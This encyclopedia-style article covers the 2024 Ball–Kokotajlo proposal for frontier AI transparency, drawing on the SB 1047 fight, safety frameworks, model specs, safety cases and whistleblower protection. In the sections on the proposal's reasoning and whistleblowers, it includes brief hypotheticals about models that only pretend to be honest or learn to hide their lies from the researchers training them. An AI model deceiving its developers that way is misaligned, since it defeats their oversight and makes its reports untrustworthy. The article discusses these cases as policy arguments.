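# Joint proposals for frontier AI transparency by safety advocates and opponents of heavy regulation, 2024 to 2025

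## The fight over California's SB 1047 and the two camps

Frontier AI transparency rules require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to tell the public what their models can do, how the companies manage the risks and what has gone wrong. In the United States, the idea gained support after September 2024 from two groups that had spent most of that year fighting over SB 1047, a California bill. AI safety advocates, who want public policy to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI, mostly backed the bill. Deregulation-minded analysts, who think early or broad AI rules usually do more harm than good, opposed it.

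About two weeks after the governor vetoed SB 1047, an opponent and a supporter of the bill published a joint proposal in TIME, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also posted it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, had criticised the bill from the week it was introduced. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written to the governor in its favour. They took one of their four measures directly from the bill and wrote the other three with the dispute over it in mind.

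### What the bill would have required

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered any model whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million in computing power. A company that fine-tuned such a model, meaning trained it further on new data, also counted as a developer if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated in June that the most advanced models at the time had used roughly a tenth of the 10^26 threshold, so the bill was aimed at the next generation of models.

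SB 1047 was meant to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of similar severity.

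Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and show the attorney general the full version on request. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine what it does).

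Most of the dispute was over liability. The bill required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, and it let the attorney general sue. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could be up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones, plus possible damages. In judging reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of the company's safety protocol, whether the company had followed it, and how it compared with those of its peers, so a published safety plan could also become evidence in a lawsuit.

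The whistleblower section barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who reported a violation to the attorney general or the labor commissioner. It also protected employees who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the employer had broken no law. Contractors and unpaid advisers working on these risks had the same protection.

These provisions were much softer than the first draft, which required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, that they could rule out dangerous capabilities before training. Bustamante, in a summary for the European Audiovisual Observatory, dates the main rewrite to 15 August 2024, when Wiener dropped the perjury penalty and a planned state Frontier Model Division. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16, and the Senate passed it 30 to 9.

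### What developers already published

Wiener's main argument for the bill was that it asked for little that was new. He said it "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made", as quoted in IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* (2024). LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill will likely head to Gov. Gavin Newsom's desk* (2024) reported that major developers had promised the White House and several foreign governments that they would test their models for dangerous capabilities. Some developers also published documents about their models and safety practices, and the names of these documents recur in every later proposal.

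A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. SB 1047's protocol was a legally binding safety framework. In a letter to the governor that August, Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, wrote that it, Google and OpenAI had such policies, that some companies had none, and that others had been vague.

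A *system card*, also called a model card, is released with a particular model and reports the model's capabilities, limits and safety tests. OpenAI issued one for GPT-4 in 2023. A *model spec* states how a developer intends its model to behave and which instructions take priority. OpenAI had published one by October 2024, and Anthropic had published both the "constitution" it uses in training and the standing instructions it gives Claude, as Ball and Kokotajlo noted.

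A *safety case* is more demanding than a system card. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system will not cause a catastrophe. A developer might report in a system card that a model gave testers no useful help with a bioweapon. To make a safety case, the developer has to argue from results like that one that the system is safe enough to run, and justify each step.

None of these publications was binding. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the same letter that nothing prevented companies from making misleading statements about their safety policies or test results, and that the public and lawmakers had no way to verify either. His statement is better evidence of the gap than a campaigner's complaint would be, because Anthropic already had such a policy and would have had to comply with the bill.

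### The safety camp and Daniel Kokotajlo

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Their odd coalition of supporters included Hollywood artists, several large unions and more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies, according to a tally from the sponsors relayed in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* (2024). Elon Musk also supported the bill.

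The clearest intellectual case for the bill is in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), written by two pioneers of modern AI, a law professor and the co-author of the field's standard textbook. They argued that AI could help people attack infrastructure or build weapons within years rather than decades, and that companies with huge incentives to hurry could not be left to judge their own precautions. They called the bill "the bare minimum". It created no licence, required no permission before training, and relied on the companies' own risk assessments. They answered the charge that the risks were science fiction by saying that, if so, companies should have no issue with being accountable for them. That answer is too quick, since audits and legal exposure cost money even if the harm never occurs.

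Kokotajlo's own argument rested less on forecasts than on what he had seen at OpenAI, where he had researched governance and alignment (how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). In August 2024 he and Saunders, another former employee, wrote to the governor in favour of the bill. *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024) explained that they had joined the company to help make its systems safe and resigned because they "lost trust that it would safely, honestly, and responsibly develop its AI systems".

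They wrote that OpenAI had demanded that departing staff give up the right ever to criticise it or lose vested equity worth millions of dollars. They also said it had released GPT-4 in India in breach of its own safety procedures, and had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns. These accusations, from two people who had fallen out with their employer, explain why they had so little faith in voluntary disclosure. They argued that employees will be the first to know if a company is doing something seriously unsafe, and that the public will hear of it only if those employees can speak. They also thought most of the bill's requirements matched promises OpenAI had already made, and took its opposition to the bill as a reason to doubt those promises. Kokotajlo went on to co-write "AI 2027", a widely read scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive.

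Anthropic stood somewhere between the camps. It had asked for amendments, got many of them, and concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still disliked the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred, and it thought the whistleblower section could be abused.

### The opposition and Dean Ball

OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to the bill. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, warned that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and asked for federal rules instead of state ones, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce also called for a national approach in its *Floor Alert* (2024), and cited the voluntary White House commitments that many of its members had signed as a reason to do without a law.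 Supporters of the bill cited the same commitments to argue that companies could easily comply.

Ball was a specialist in state policy who had run a programme on state and local governance at Stanford's Hoover Institution. He moved to the Mercatus Center at George Mason University during 2024, according to the Alexander Hamilton Institute, on whose board he sits. He published his first critique, *California's Effort to Strangle AI* (2024), in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, within days of the bill's introduction. His main argument was that nobody can guarantee in advance that a general-purpose tool will not be misused. Apple, he pointed out, cannot guarantee that nobody will commit a crime with a MacBook. He also had GPT-4 write an email for a supposed IT director at a wastewater plant, asking all staff to reset their passwords. The email was harmless as written, but a hacker could turn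 it into an attack just by adding a malicious link.

This objection was strong against the February text, which required sworn certifications. It is weaker against the August text, which asked for reasonable care rather than a guarantee. Ball then objected instead that the bill was vague. On a podcast from the legal site Lawfare (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024, *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*), he said models were changing so fast that nobody knew what reasonable care meant in practice, or when a model had "materially enabled" a harm.

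No small developer spends $100 million on a training run, and the final text, unlike the early draft, did not cover cheaper models that performed as well as the largest ones. But the bill could still harm small developers indirectly, because many startups and academics build on open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that people would stop doing so if the original developer had to be able to switch the model off, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported. That fear fits the final text poorly, since the shutdown duty applied only to models and copies under the developer's control. Liability was the more serious problem, because a developer's duty of care extended to many modified copies of its model, and a company like Meta cannot see what people do with weights it has released. Ball said he had heard supporters explain how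 open models could survive under the bill as they became much more capable, and had never believed them.

Some opponents were Democrats who did not object to regulating technology. Two members of Congress from California, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), told the Assembly's speaker that the bill relied on tests and standards that barely existed yet, and that it focused on speculative misuse over demonstrated misuse such as scams. In the same letter, they said they would support its whistleblower protections and praised its public reporting requirements. So by August, some of the bill's critics had already identified parts they could accept.

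They also thought states should defer to the federal government on this subject. Ball went further and helped draft a model federal bill to block state laws like SB 1047, which his co-author presented in From the New World's *Making SB 1047 Illegal* (2024). When a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject, it is called *preemption*. Saunders and Kokotajlo did not object to Congress preempting state laws later if it passed its own rules, but they did not expect Congress to pass any and did not want California to wait.

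Ball thought the dispute depended largely on how capable and dangerous people expected AI to become. Someone who expects enormously powerful systems within a few years will find a $10 million penalty trivial and a delay reckless. Someone who expects a useful but ordinary technology will see the same bill as a burden on research. Neither side could prove the other wrong in 2024, and the people with the best evidence worked at the AI companies.

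Ball later advised the White House science office on AI, then joined the Foundation for American Innovation. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, lists him at OpenAI.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's use of size and cost to decide which models to regulate. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law confined to the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

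Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who hosted the Lawfare podcast, found Newsom's veto message confusing. If small models are dangerous too, he reasoned, that is a reason to regulate more models, yet Newsom also wanted to protect innovation. Ball agreed but thought Newsom had a point about thresholds. OpenAI had just released its o1 models, which improve their answers by using more computing power while responding to a user. They led on benchmarks, yet Ball thought they would probably have fallen below the bill's threshold. Newsom may also have had reasons he didn't state. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* (2025) attributed the veto to industry pressure. Rozenshtein said Newsom's national ambitions might have played a part, but that he had no idea.

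Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", and convened a group of experts to advise on next steps. He raised no objection to publishing safety plans or protecting whistleblowers.

Ball discussed the same parts of the bill on the podcast days after the veto. He said that some of the bill's ideas, including whistleblower protections and perhaps audits of safety plans, might be worth passing on their own, preferably at the federal level. His first priority was to narrow the gap between what he knew about the direction of AI and what people inside OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta knew. He said that he and a friend would soon have a proposal on transparency.

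## The October 2024 proposal and its four measures

TIME published the proposal on 15 October 2024. Ball and Kokotajlo wrote that they still disagreed about SB 1047 but had privately found wide agreement about the state of AI. The article is short, and they explained much of what they meant only later, in a long interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution titled *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*.

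### The reasoning

The October 2024 proposal started from how little anyone knew about where AI was heading. Some forecasters expected AI to matter about as much as word processing over the next decade. Others compared it to smartphones or the internet, and still others expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the proposal described as a new species smarter and more capable than humans. Developers train neural networks rather than program them, so a new model's abilities can surprise even the people who built it.

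The two were uncertain for different reasons. On the podcast, Ball said he thought some of the hype and some of the risks were overblown, because institutions take longer to adopt a technology than people expect. But he had read a 2021 essay in which Kokotajlo forecast the years up to 2026, and he found the part about 2024 so accurate that he could not easily dismiss Kokotajlo's warnings of catastrophe. Kokotajlo said he had been wrong about propaganda and censorship, because he had assumed that governments would quickly use AI for both once it was technically possible.

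The next problem was that the most advanced research was happening inside OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta, which by then rarely published it. Kokotajlo gave an example from OpenAI's cafeteria, where he and other researchers used to argue about whether their training methods would produce an honest model or one that only pretended to be honest. Some colleagues took the worry seriously and others thought it silly, but academics could not take part in the discussion. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, also starts from the information that developers hold, and proposes that they report it to government, industry and civil society.

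The companies had all said that AI policy should be made democratically. Ball and Kokotajlo replied that this was "simply impossible" if the public, and even many experts, did not know what the companies were building. An ill-informed public might pass harmful laws or fail to act when it needed to. Ball had mostly feared the first and Kokotajlo the second, so both could accept this argument without settling their dispute over SB 1047. "Impossible" is too strong, since California's legislature had just spent months debating and rewriting a bill with the information it had. But legislators did have to guess how capable the next models would be.

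Their last concern was that a company might build a world-changing AI system almost entirely in secret, known only to the company and perhaps the most senior American officials. Kokotajlo and Ball thought such an imbalance of power was incompatible with republican government. Kokotajlo explained on the podcast that a developer spends billions of dollars training one model and can then run as many copies as its computers allow. Whoever controls the data centre, he said, controls all the copies more completely than any dictator has controlled an army. Ball disagreed with some of the details and thought small, cheap models might spread power more widely, but he had started writing about AI because he feared that only a few institutions would have superintelligence.

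They concluded that transparency had fewer drawbacks than other kinds of regulation and was more likely to win wide support. Ball went further on the podcast, saying he doubted that anyone could write good detailed rules in the next few years. But he thought policy could improve the information that companies, employees and lawmakers act on.

### Disclosure of new capabilities

A frontier developer would inform the public when it first observed that a model had reached a "novel and major capability". Which capabilities count as major would depend on the developer's own safety framework. The developer would disclose only that it had reached the capability, and could keep the method secret. It could also disclose this through the federal AI Safety Institute, which could announce the capability without naming the developer.

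A developer without a safety framework has no thresholds to cross, so the measure works only if every developer publishes a framework. Ball and Kokotajlo left this requirement out of the article, but Ball said on The Cognitive Revolution that it was part of the proposal and that most of the companies had already published frameworks. His example was Anthropic's framework, which groups safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All of Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2, and under the measure the public would learn when one first reached ASL-3.

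This approach spares legislators from defining dangerous capabilities in a statute that might soon be out of date. It also lets the developer decide what triggers an announcement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on the day the TIME article came out, had formal thresholds for only two things: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the automation of AI research. Anthropic listed hacking only as a capability that needed investigation, and left out persuasion because it thought the subject too poorly understood. A model that was much better at hacking might therefore have triggered no announcement.

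A developer can also rewrite its framework. Anthropic lists seven further versions of its policy between March 2025 and July 2026. The research centre GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describes the February 2026 version as a substantial update. A rewrite need not reduce disclosure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, provides for risk reports, with sections on publication, redactions and external review. But Ball and Kokotajlo set no minimum content for a framework and no rules for changing it, so a developer could raise the threshold to avoid an announcement.

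### Publication of the model spec

Ball and Kokotajlo also wanted developers to write and publish model specs or similar documents. Regulation, voluntary commitments or industry standards would create a general expectation that developers do so. No particular event would trigger publication, and the two did not mention redacting these documents.

They gave three reasons for making the spec public. Users who can read it can tell whether a model's odd behaviour is intended, and researchers can collect the unintended cases and learn from them. Outsiders can find problems in the document, much as they find bugs in open-source code. The third reason, which they considered the most important, is that people have a democratic right to know what goals and principles AI systems learn to follow as those systems become more powerful and spread through the economy and government.

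Kokotajlo explained on the podcast why he cared so much about this. OpenAI's spec contains a chain of command in which OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of a business that builds a product on the model, then the user's wishes. No law required companies to reveal the upper levels, and he said it was almost normal for models to lie to users about them. He recalled that Google's Gemini had put racially diverse people into pictures whether or not users wanted them, because of instructions hidden from users. People mostly laughed at that, but he found it terrifying to imagine the same arrangement with AGI, when everyone would be taking advice from systems whose real agenda only a few people at the company knew.

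OpenAI gives a reason similar to the proposal's for publishing its Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the spec as a public reference point that people can use to understand, criticise and help improve OpenAI's approach.

However, a model might not follow its spec. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* lists how to evaluate adherence, and whether and how to regulate it, among the open questions. Ball and Kokotajlo did not ask developers for evidence of adherence. They also did not specify how detailed a spec has to be, whether a developer has to publish one for a model it uses only internally, or whether it has to announce changes to its spec.

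### Publication of safety cases

Frontier developers would have to publish their safety cases. Ball and Kokotajlo described these as explanations of how a model will pursue its intended goals and obey its intended principles, or at least of why it will not cause a catastrophe. The cases would cover internal models, so the public might read one before the model's release. Developers could redact the public version to protect sensitive intellectual property. No regulator would have to approve a case. Publication was meant to let scientists and the public judge the cases and send feedback.

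Ball and Kokotajlo defined a safety case slightly differently. Ball described it as showing that a particular model is consistent with the developer's safety framework and its other published policies, which a developer with a weak framework could easily do. Kokotajlo described it as explaining why the bad things that other people worry about will not happen. His version is harder to satisfy because outsiders decide which concerns the developer must address.

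He did not expect much from early safety cases. For GPT-4, he would have accepted a single paragraph arguing that the model was too dumb to take over the world or to concentrate power in a few hands. He expected that as models improved, the public would ask harder questions, the company's press office would pass them to its researchers, and the document would grow to many pages of experiments. He acknowledged that some people had accused him of "safety washing" for using the term "safety case" so loosely, since safety cases in other industries are stricter and may have to include a numerical estimate of the risk.

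Even a loose requirement could reveal a lot. Kokotajlo said that, as far as he knew, the closest OpenAI had come to a technical plan for aligning AGI was a two- or three-page appendix to a research paper. Nearly everyone he had talked to thought the plan probably would not work. He was still glad it had been published, because outsiders could criticise it, and he wanted every company to publish such plans.

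The article's biggest omission is that it does not specify whether a developer should publish a safety case before training a model, before its own staff start using the model, or on the day of release. Ball and Kokotajlo also did not say who would check that a redaction was justified. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could at least have asked for the full version of a developer's safety protocol.

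### Whistleblower protection

Ball and Kokotajlo proposed the whistleblower protections in the last version of SB 1047 as a starting point for discussion, because they thought these were "reasonably close to the ideal". That version protected employees who reported violations of the bill or an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to the National Law Review, this partly addressed the concerns of AI company employees who had signed an open letter in June 2024 asking companies not to retaliate against staff who reported concerns outside the company when internal processes failed.

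Besides banning retaliation, the text that the California Legislature passed required a developer to give employees an anonymous way to report problems internally, and to give monthly updates to anyone who reported one. At least once a quarter, the developer had to share the reports with directors and officers not implicated in them. The attorney general or labor commissioner could publish a complaint, or a summary of it, if that served the public interest, but first had to remove confidential information and anything likely to endanger the public.

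Ball called this measure essential whether or not the other three were adopted. If the government does not audit or investigate companies, he said, it needs employees to reveal when a company has ignored its own published plan. Both men wanted these reports to go privately to the government, because an employee often cannot prove a claim without revealing trade secrets. Ball suggested sending them to the Department of Justice or the AI Safety Institute, and Kokotajlo liked the idea of an anonymous hotline.

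Kokotajlo also gave an example of the sort of decision he wanted someone outside the company to see. A company is using a model to automate most of its research, and finds that the model is sometimes dishonest. Stopping would mean falling behind competitors. Someone suggests training the model against every lie they have caught, and carrying on once they stop catching any. The model may then be honest, or it may just be better at hiding its lies. He did not trust a few people with large conflicts of interest to make that decision in secret.

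Moving SB 1047's whistleblower section into another law would be difficult because the section relied on the bill's requirement that developers follow their safety protocols as written. Under that requirement, an employee who reported a broken promise was also reporting a violation of the law. Without it, the employee would need reasonable cause to believe that the broken promise had created an unreasonable risk of critical harm to be protected. Ball and Kokotajlo wanted whistleblowers to hold companies to "their own commitments", but they named no legal duty that would make this possible.

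### A biological capability found during training

Anthropic's October 2024 policy calls for a comprehensive assessment when a model shows a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. Testers use versions without the usual safety training, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. In biology, they assess whether the model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a biological weapon and use it.

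The tests and the decision should take about a month. After the tests, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the model is far enough below the threshold. If they cannot show that it is, the company acts as though the model has crossed the threshold.

It is unclear when the developer has "first observed" the capability, which could be the day of the first alarming test result or the day of the executives' decision some weeks later. Ball talked about a company being "really convinced", which suggests the later date. A company that tightens its safeguards only because it cannot rule out the danger may never be convinced, and so might never announce anything. This is a realistic problem. An unofficial summary of Anthropic's February 2026 announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which models pass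 the readily available biology tests, but the evidence is too weak to make a strong public case that the risk is high.

If the developer decides to report, it could notify the AI Safety Institute, which would then announce that a frontier developer has a model that has crossed the developer's own threshold for help with biological weapons. The public would not learn how the company had done it, and might not learn which company it was. The company might still be easy to identify, since Ball and Kokotajlo named only four frontier companies, especially if the notice quoted its threshold word for word. Federal officials would also know more than the public, and sooner. This is somewhat at odds with Ball and Kokotajlo's fear of knowledge shared only by companies and the top of government, although the public would at least know that the model existed.

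People could learn from the model spec how the developer wants the model to respond to a request for help with a pathogen. If the spec was already public, they could read it on the day of the announcement. After release, a user who received dangerous instructions would know that the model had malfunctioned rather than followed company policy. The spec would not show how often this happens.

The public would learn the most from the safety case. Under Anthropic's policy, the developer would now need to show that people who persistently try to misuse the model are highly unlikely to get consistent and dangerous help from it, and that the weights are strongly protected against theft. In the public version, it could redact commercially sensitive details of its methods. A security expert could still challenge the assumptions. For example, the ASL-3 security standard does not cover state hacking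 programmes that target the developer specifically, and an expert might consider that gap reckless for a model with this ability. The developer could release the model despite the objection.

Suppose the managers decide the tests were faulty and announce nothing. A biologist on the testing team disagrees. Under SB 1047, she could take the results to the attorney general, and the company could not punish her for it. The public would hear about it only if officials chose to publish her complaint. If the company had only voluntarily committed to announcing capabilities, its silence might not break any law, and her protection would depend on whether she had good reason to think the risk was unreasonable.

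### What the proposal leaves out

Ball and Kokotajlo proposed no penalties, so even if their measures became law, a company would not know what penalty it might face for failing to disclose. They also set no deadlines, so the developer in the biology example could wait until the model was ready for release and still argue that it had informed the public. Ball and Kokotajlo did not define "frontier" labs and companies by computing power, spending or anything else, so a smaller company that found the same capability could not tell whether the measures applied to it.

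The article does not provide for audits, and nobody outside the company would check whether a safety case was accurate or a capability notice was missing. In *AI #86*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the proposal but wanted to add ways to verify that companies gave complete answers and to intervene if what they disclosed was unacceptable.

The TIME proposal also leaves out liability, the most disputed part of SB 1047. Ball had said on Lawfare that transparency about safety plans helped clarify what the bill meant by reasonable care. The proposal sets no standard of care, so a published plan would have none to clarify. A plaintiff might still use a company's safety case against it under ordinary negligence law, but Ball and Kokotajlo did not discuss that.

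The proposal includes no general duty to report incidents. The developer in the example would have to announce that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. If thieves copied the model's weights a week later, it would not have to tell anyone, although SB 1047 would have required a report. This is a serious gap in a proposal meant to show the public what is going on inside AI companies. The reasoning behind the proposal did not require this omission, because an incident report, like a capability notice, need not reveal how a company trained its model.

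Ball and Kokotajlo offered all four measures either as public policy or as voluntary commitments. This made the proposal easier to support, because a reader could like the ideas without wanting a new law. They did not specify whether Congress or the states should pass any such law. They wrote that each measure would be useful without the others.

Anthropic's policy of the same day gives a fair idea of what voluntary commitments could achieve. The company promised to publish key materials about its evaluations, with sensitive information removed. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described its assessment methods as "inspired by safety case methodologies". Anthropic also let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously, and promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. One developer was therefore already doing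 part of what the article asked for. But Anthropic could change the policy whenever it chose, and a voluntary promise is weakest for whistleblowers, who would have to rely on the word of the company they were reporting.

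## What each author conceded, and the first objections

Ball and Kokotajlo agreed on four measures while still disagreeing about SB 1047, so each left out things he wanted. Some of what they kept, however, was something one of them already wanted. Nathan Labenz interviewed them together on The Cognitive Revolution and pressed both on what they would have preferred. Their answers help separate their concessions from the views they already held.

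### Ball's concessions

Ball's main concession was that the law could compel disclosure. In the TIME article, he accepted regulation as one way to get model specs published and described publishing safety cases as a requirement. In August 2024, on The Cognitive Revolution episode *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, he had argued that regulating AI models themselves, rather than what people do with them, was a radical step even if the first law was mild, and compared it to being "a little bit pregnant". A law requiring companies to publish documents about their frontier models would be a small step of that kind.

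He had moved less than this suggests, since he was open to a disclosure law before the article came out. In the same August conversation, he said a simplified federal version of SB 1047 could "basically get the job done" for the next few years. The day after the veto, in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, he suggested that legislators break the bill into smaller pieces. He bet that serious work on any one of them would produce something sensible. In October he added support for particular measures but did not insist that Congress pass them, even though he had warned in August that Texas would never accept being regulated by Sacramento.

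Ball also changed his position on whistleblower protections. In his post on the veto, he had counted "broad whistleblower protections" among the provisions that made SB 1047 too sweeping. Two weeks later he accepted the bill's wording as close to ideal. This was a small concession, since almost nobody had fought over that part of the bill. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about the whistleblower protections even in their lengthy letters to lawmakers.

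In the interview, both men described narrower protections than those in the text they had endorsed. Ball spoke of protecting employees from lawsuits after they had gone privately to the government. Kokotajlo said such employees "can still be fired", and that what mattered was whether they were breaking the law. He was thinking of his own departure from OpenAI, when some people advised him to sign the exit papers and criticise the company anyway because it would not dare to sue, but he wanted to be legally in the clear. SB 1047 also barred companies from retaliating against employees who reported problems, so a law based on the interview would be much weaker than one based on the article.

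### Kokotajlo's concessions

Kokotajlo gave up more, since the article's package was much weaker than SB 1047. It left out the bill's lawsuits, audits and duty to hold back dangerous models. He had already told The Markup in August that the bill, though a step in the right direction, was not enough to prevent the potential harms of AI.

His largest concession was on safety cases, which companies would write themselves and no regulator could reject. In the same August interview, he said he did not think OpenAI should be trusted to follow its own procedures with a lot of money, power and reputation at stake. That is hard to reconcile with letting OpenAI write its own safety case. He answered that public pressure would raise the standard without "a government bureaucracy telling you what isn't good enough".

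Kokotajlo also conceded that companies could stay anonymous when they reported a new capability. He wanted someone to hold companies to their promises, but if the AI Safety Institute announced a capability without naming the developer, the public could not check whether that developer had then taken the precautions in its own safety framework.

Accepting redactions and leaving out licensing cost him less, since SB 1047 had also allowed redactions and had never included a licence.

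Kokotajlo gave up most of the measures he wanted but kept transparency and whistleblower protection, both of which he had given as reasons for supporting SB 1047. He had also signed the June 2024 open letter from AI company employees, which asked companies to let staff report concerns anonymously to independent experts. He told Labenz that if the law was going to mandate only one thing, it should be this set of transparency measures.

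### What disclosure is for

Ball and Kokotajlo wanted the same documents for different reasons. Ball saw transparency as an alternative to most binding rules, at least for a while. He told Labenz that the next couple of years should be "largely self governed", and that transparency would help self-governance go well. Kokotajlo wanted regulation that moved decisions about frontier AI from the companies to the government and the public, and he saw transparency as a way to gather the evidence for binding rules. In his view, disclosure "sets the stage for more competent weighty regulations or interventions later".

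Ball and Kokotajlo differed partly in how far they trusted the companies. Ball thought the companies were "pretty responsible actors" and saw OpenAI as a young company struggling with very fast growth. (He has since joined OpenAI to build a frontier AI policy team, as he announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.) Kokotajlo thought that people racing to beat competitors convince themselves of whatever helps them compete, and will therefore take on far too much risk. He said this was a normal human failing and a problem across the industry. Ball agreed that incentives matter a great deal, and did not think his hunch about OpenAI's culture should settle the matter.

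They also disagreed about what sort of problem alignment is. Ball's intuition was that developers could get by with fixing faults as they found them. Kokotajlo replied by comparing this to how SpaceX tests its Starship rocket: it clears the area, accepts that the rocket may explode, and learns from the failure. He imagined that the company takes far more care before it puts people on board. He thought the first approach was right for models like GPT-4, whose mistakes are survivable, but that developers would need the second around the level of AGI, when a single hidden fault could get out of control before anyone noticed.

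Ball said he did not know who was right. He pointed out that companies have every incentive to believe in muddling through, because that is how they solve their other engineering problems, and that only they can properly investigate the question. This is probably the best argument for disclosure in the interview, since it holds whoever is right. But if Kokotajlo is right, a document published after something has gone wrong may come too late to help.

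Labenz then asked why they didn't go further and have outsiders inspect models during training. Kokotajlo agreed at once. Ball thought the government would do this very badly, worrying about offensive language while missing the serious dangers. He said the resulting AGI would say nothing mean, "but it might kill us all". He preferred private institutions, and gave the example of insurance, which merchants developed over centuries to manage the risk of losing ships and cargo. He thought organisations that test AI models, such as METR, might grow into something similar. Kokotajlo said he was calling for government oversight only for lack of better options and would love to see a private institution of this kind. The two agreed more about outside checks than about almost anything else they had left out of the article.

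Neither Kokotajlo nor Ball has abandoned his larger view. Axios' *First look* (July 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by forcing AI companies to be more transparent. Lawfare's podcast described the plan, "AI 2040", as one in which the United States and China are extremely open about AI research to avoid racing each other. Kokotajlo still wants transparency, but now as part of a plan to slow AI down, which is far from what Ball had in mind.

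### Whether transparency has a lower downside

Ball and Kokotajlo wrote that transparency was "lower-downside" than other possible regulations, but they did not argue the point in the article. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047, had argued for it on The Cognitive Revolution that August. He said a licensing system or an international pause was so burdensome that it made sense only for someone with a particular forecast of where AI was going. Transparency and whistleblower protection were much less burdensome, so he thought they were worth having whether AI's effects turned out to be enormous or fairly ordinary. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, made a similar case in 2025 in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. He said disclosure rules did not dictate what companies did and only requested the information needed to judge whether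 they were telling the truth.

Labenz worried about how companies might respond to a disclosure rule. A company might get rid of the employees most likely to blow the whistle, or tell fewer of its staff what it was working on. It might also stop writing a model spec, train its models on users' thumbs-up ratings instead, and present this as letting the people decide. Any of these responses would leave the public less informed than intended, and the first two could make the company more dangerous.

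Ball answered each objection, with varying success. On whistleblowers, he admitted he was making a bet. He guessed that only about 250 people matter at these companies, and that many of them are honest and too valuable to lose. Kokotajlo thought it entirely possible that companies would push such people out, but supported the protections anyway. Ball said secrecy inside the companies was already growing for security reasons, and that published documents would at least bring in ideas from outside.

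Ball doubted that companies would drop their specs, because controlling how a model behaves is central to making a good product. Kokotajlo mostly agreed about the present but expected this to change. For example, researchers might find a way to make a model's written reasoning reflect its actual reasoning, but a model built that way might need three times as much computing power to perform as well. Safety would then conflict with commercial interest, and Ball's reassurance would no longer hold.

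Disclosure can also reveal secrets. Ball said in the joint interview that he did not want everything inside OpenAI to become public, because its intellectual property matters to national security and the economy. Redactions lower this risk but also reduce what the public learns.

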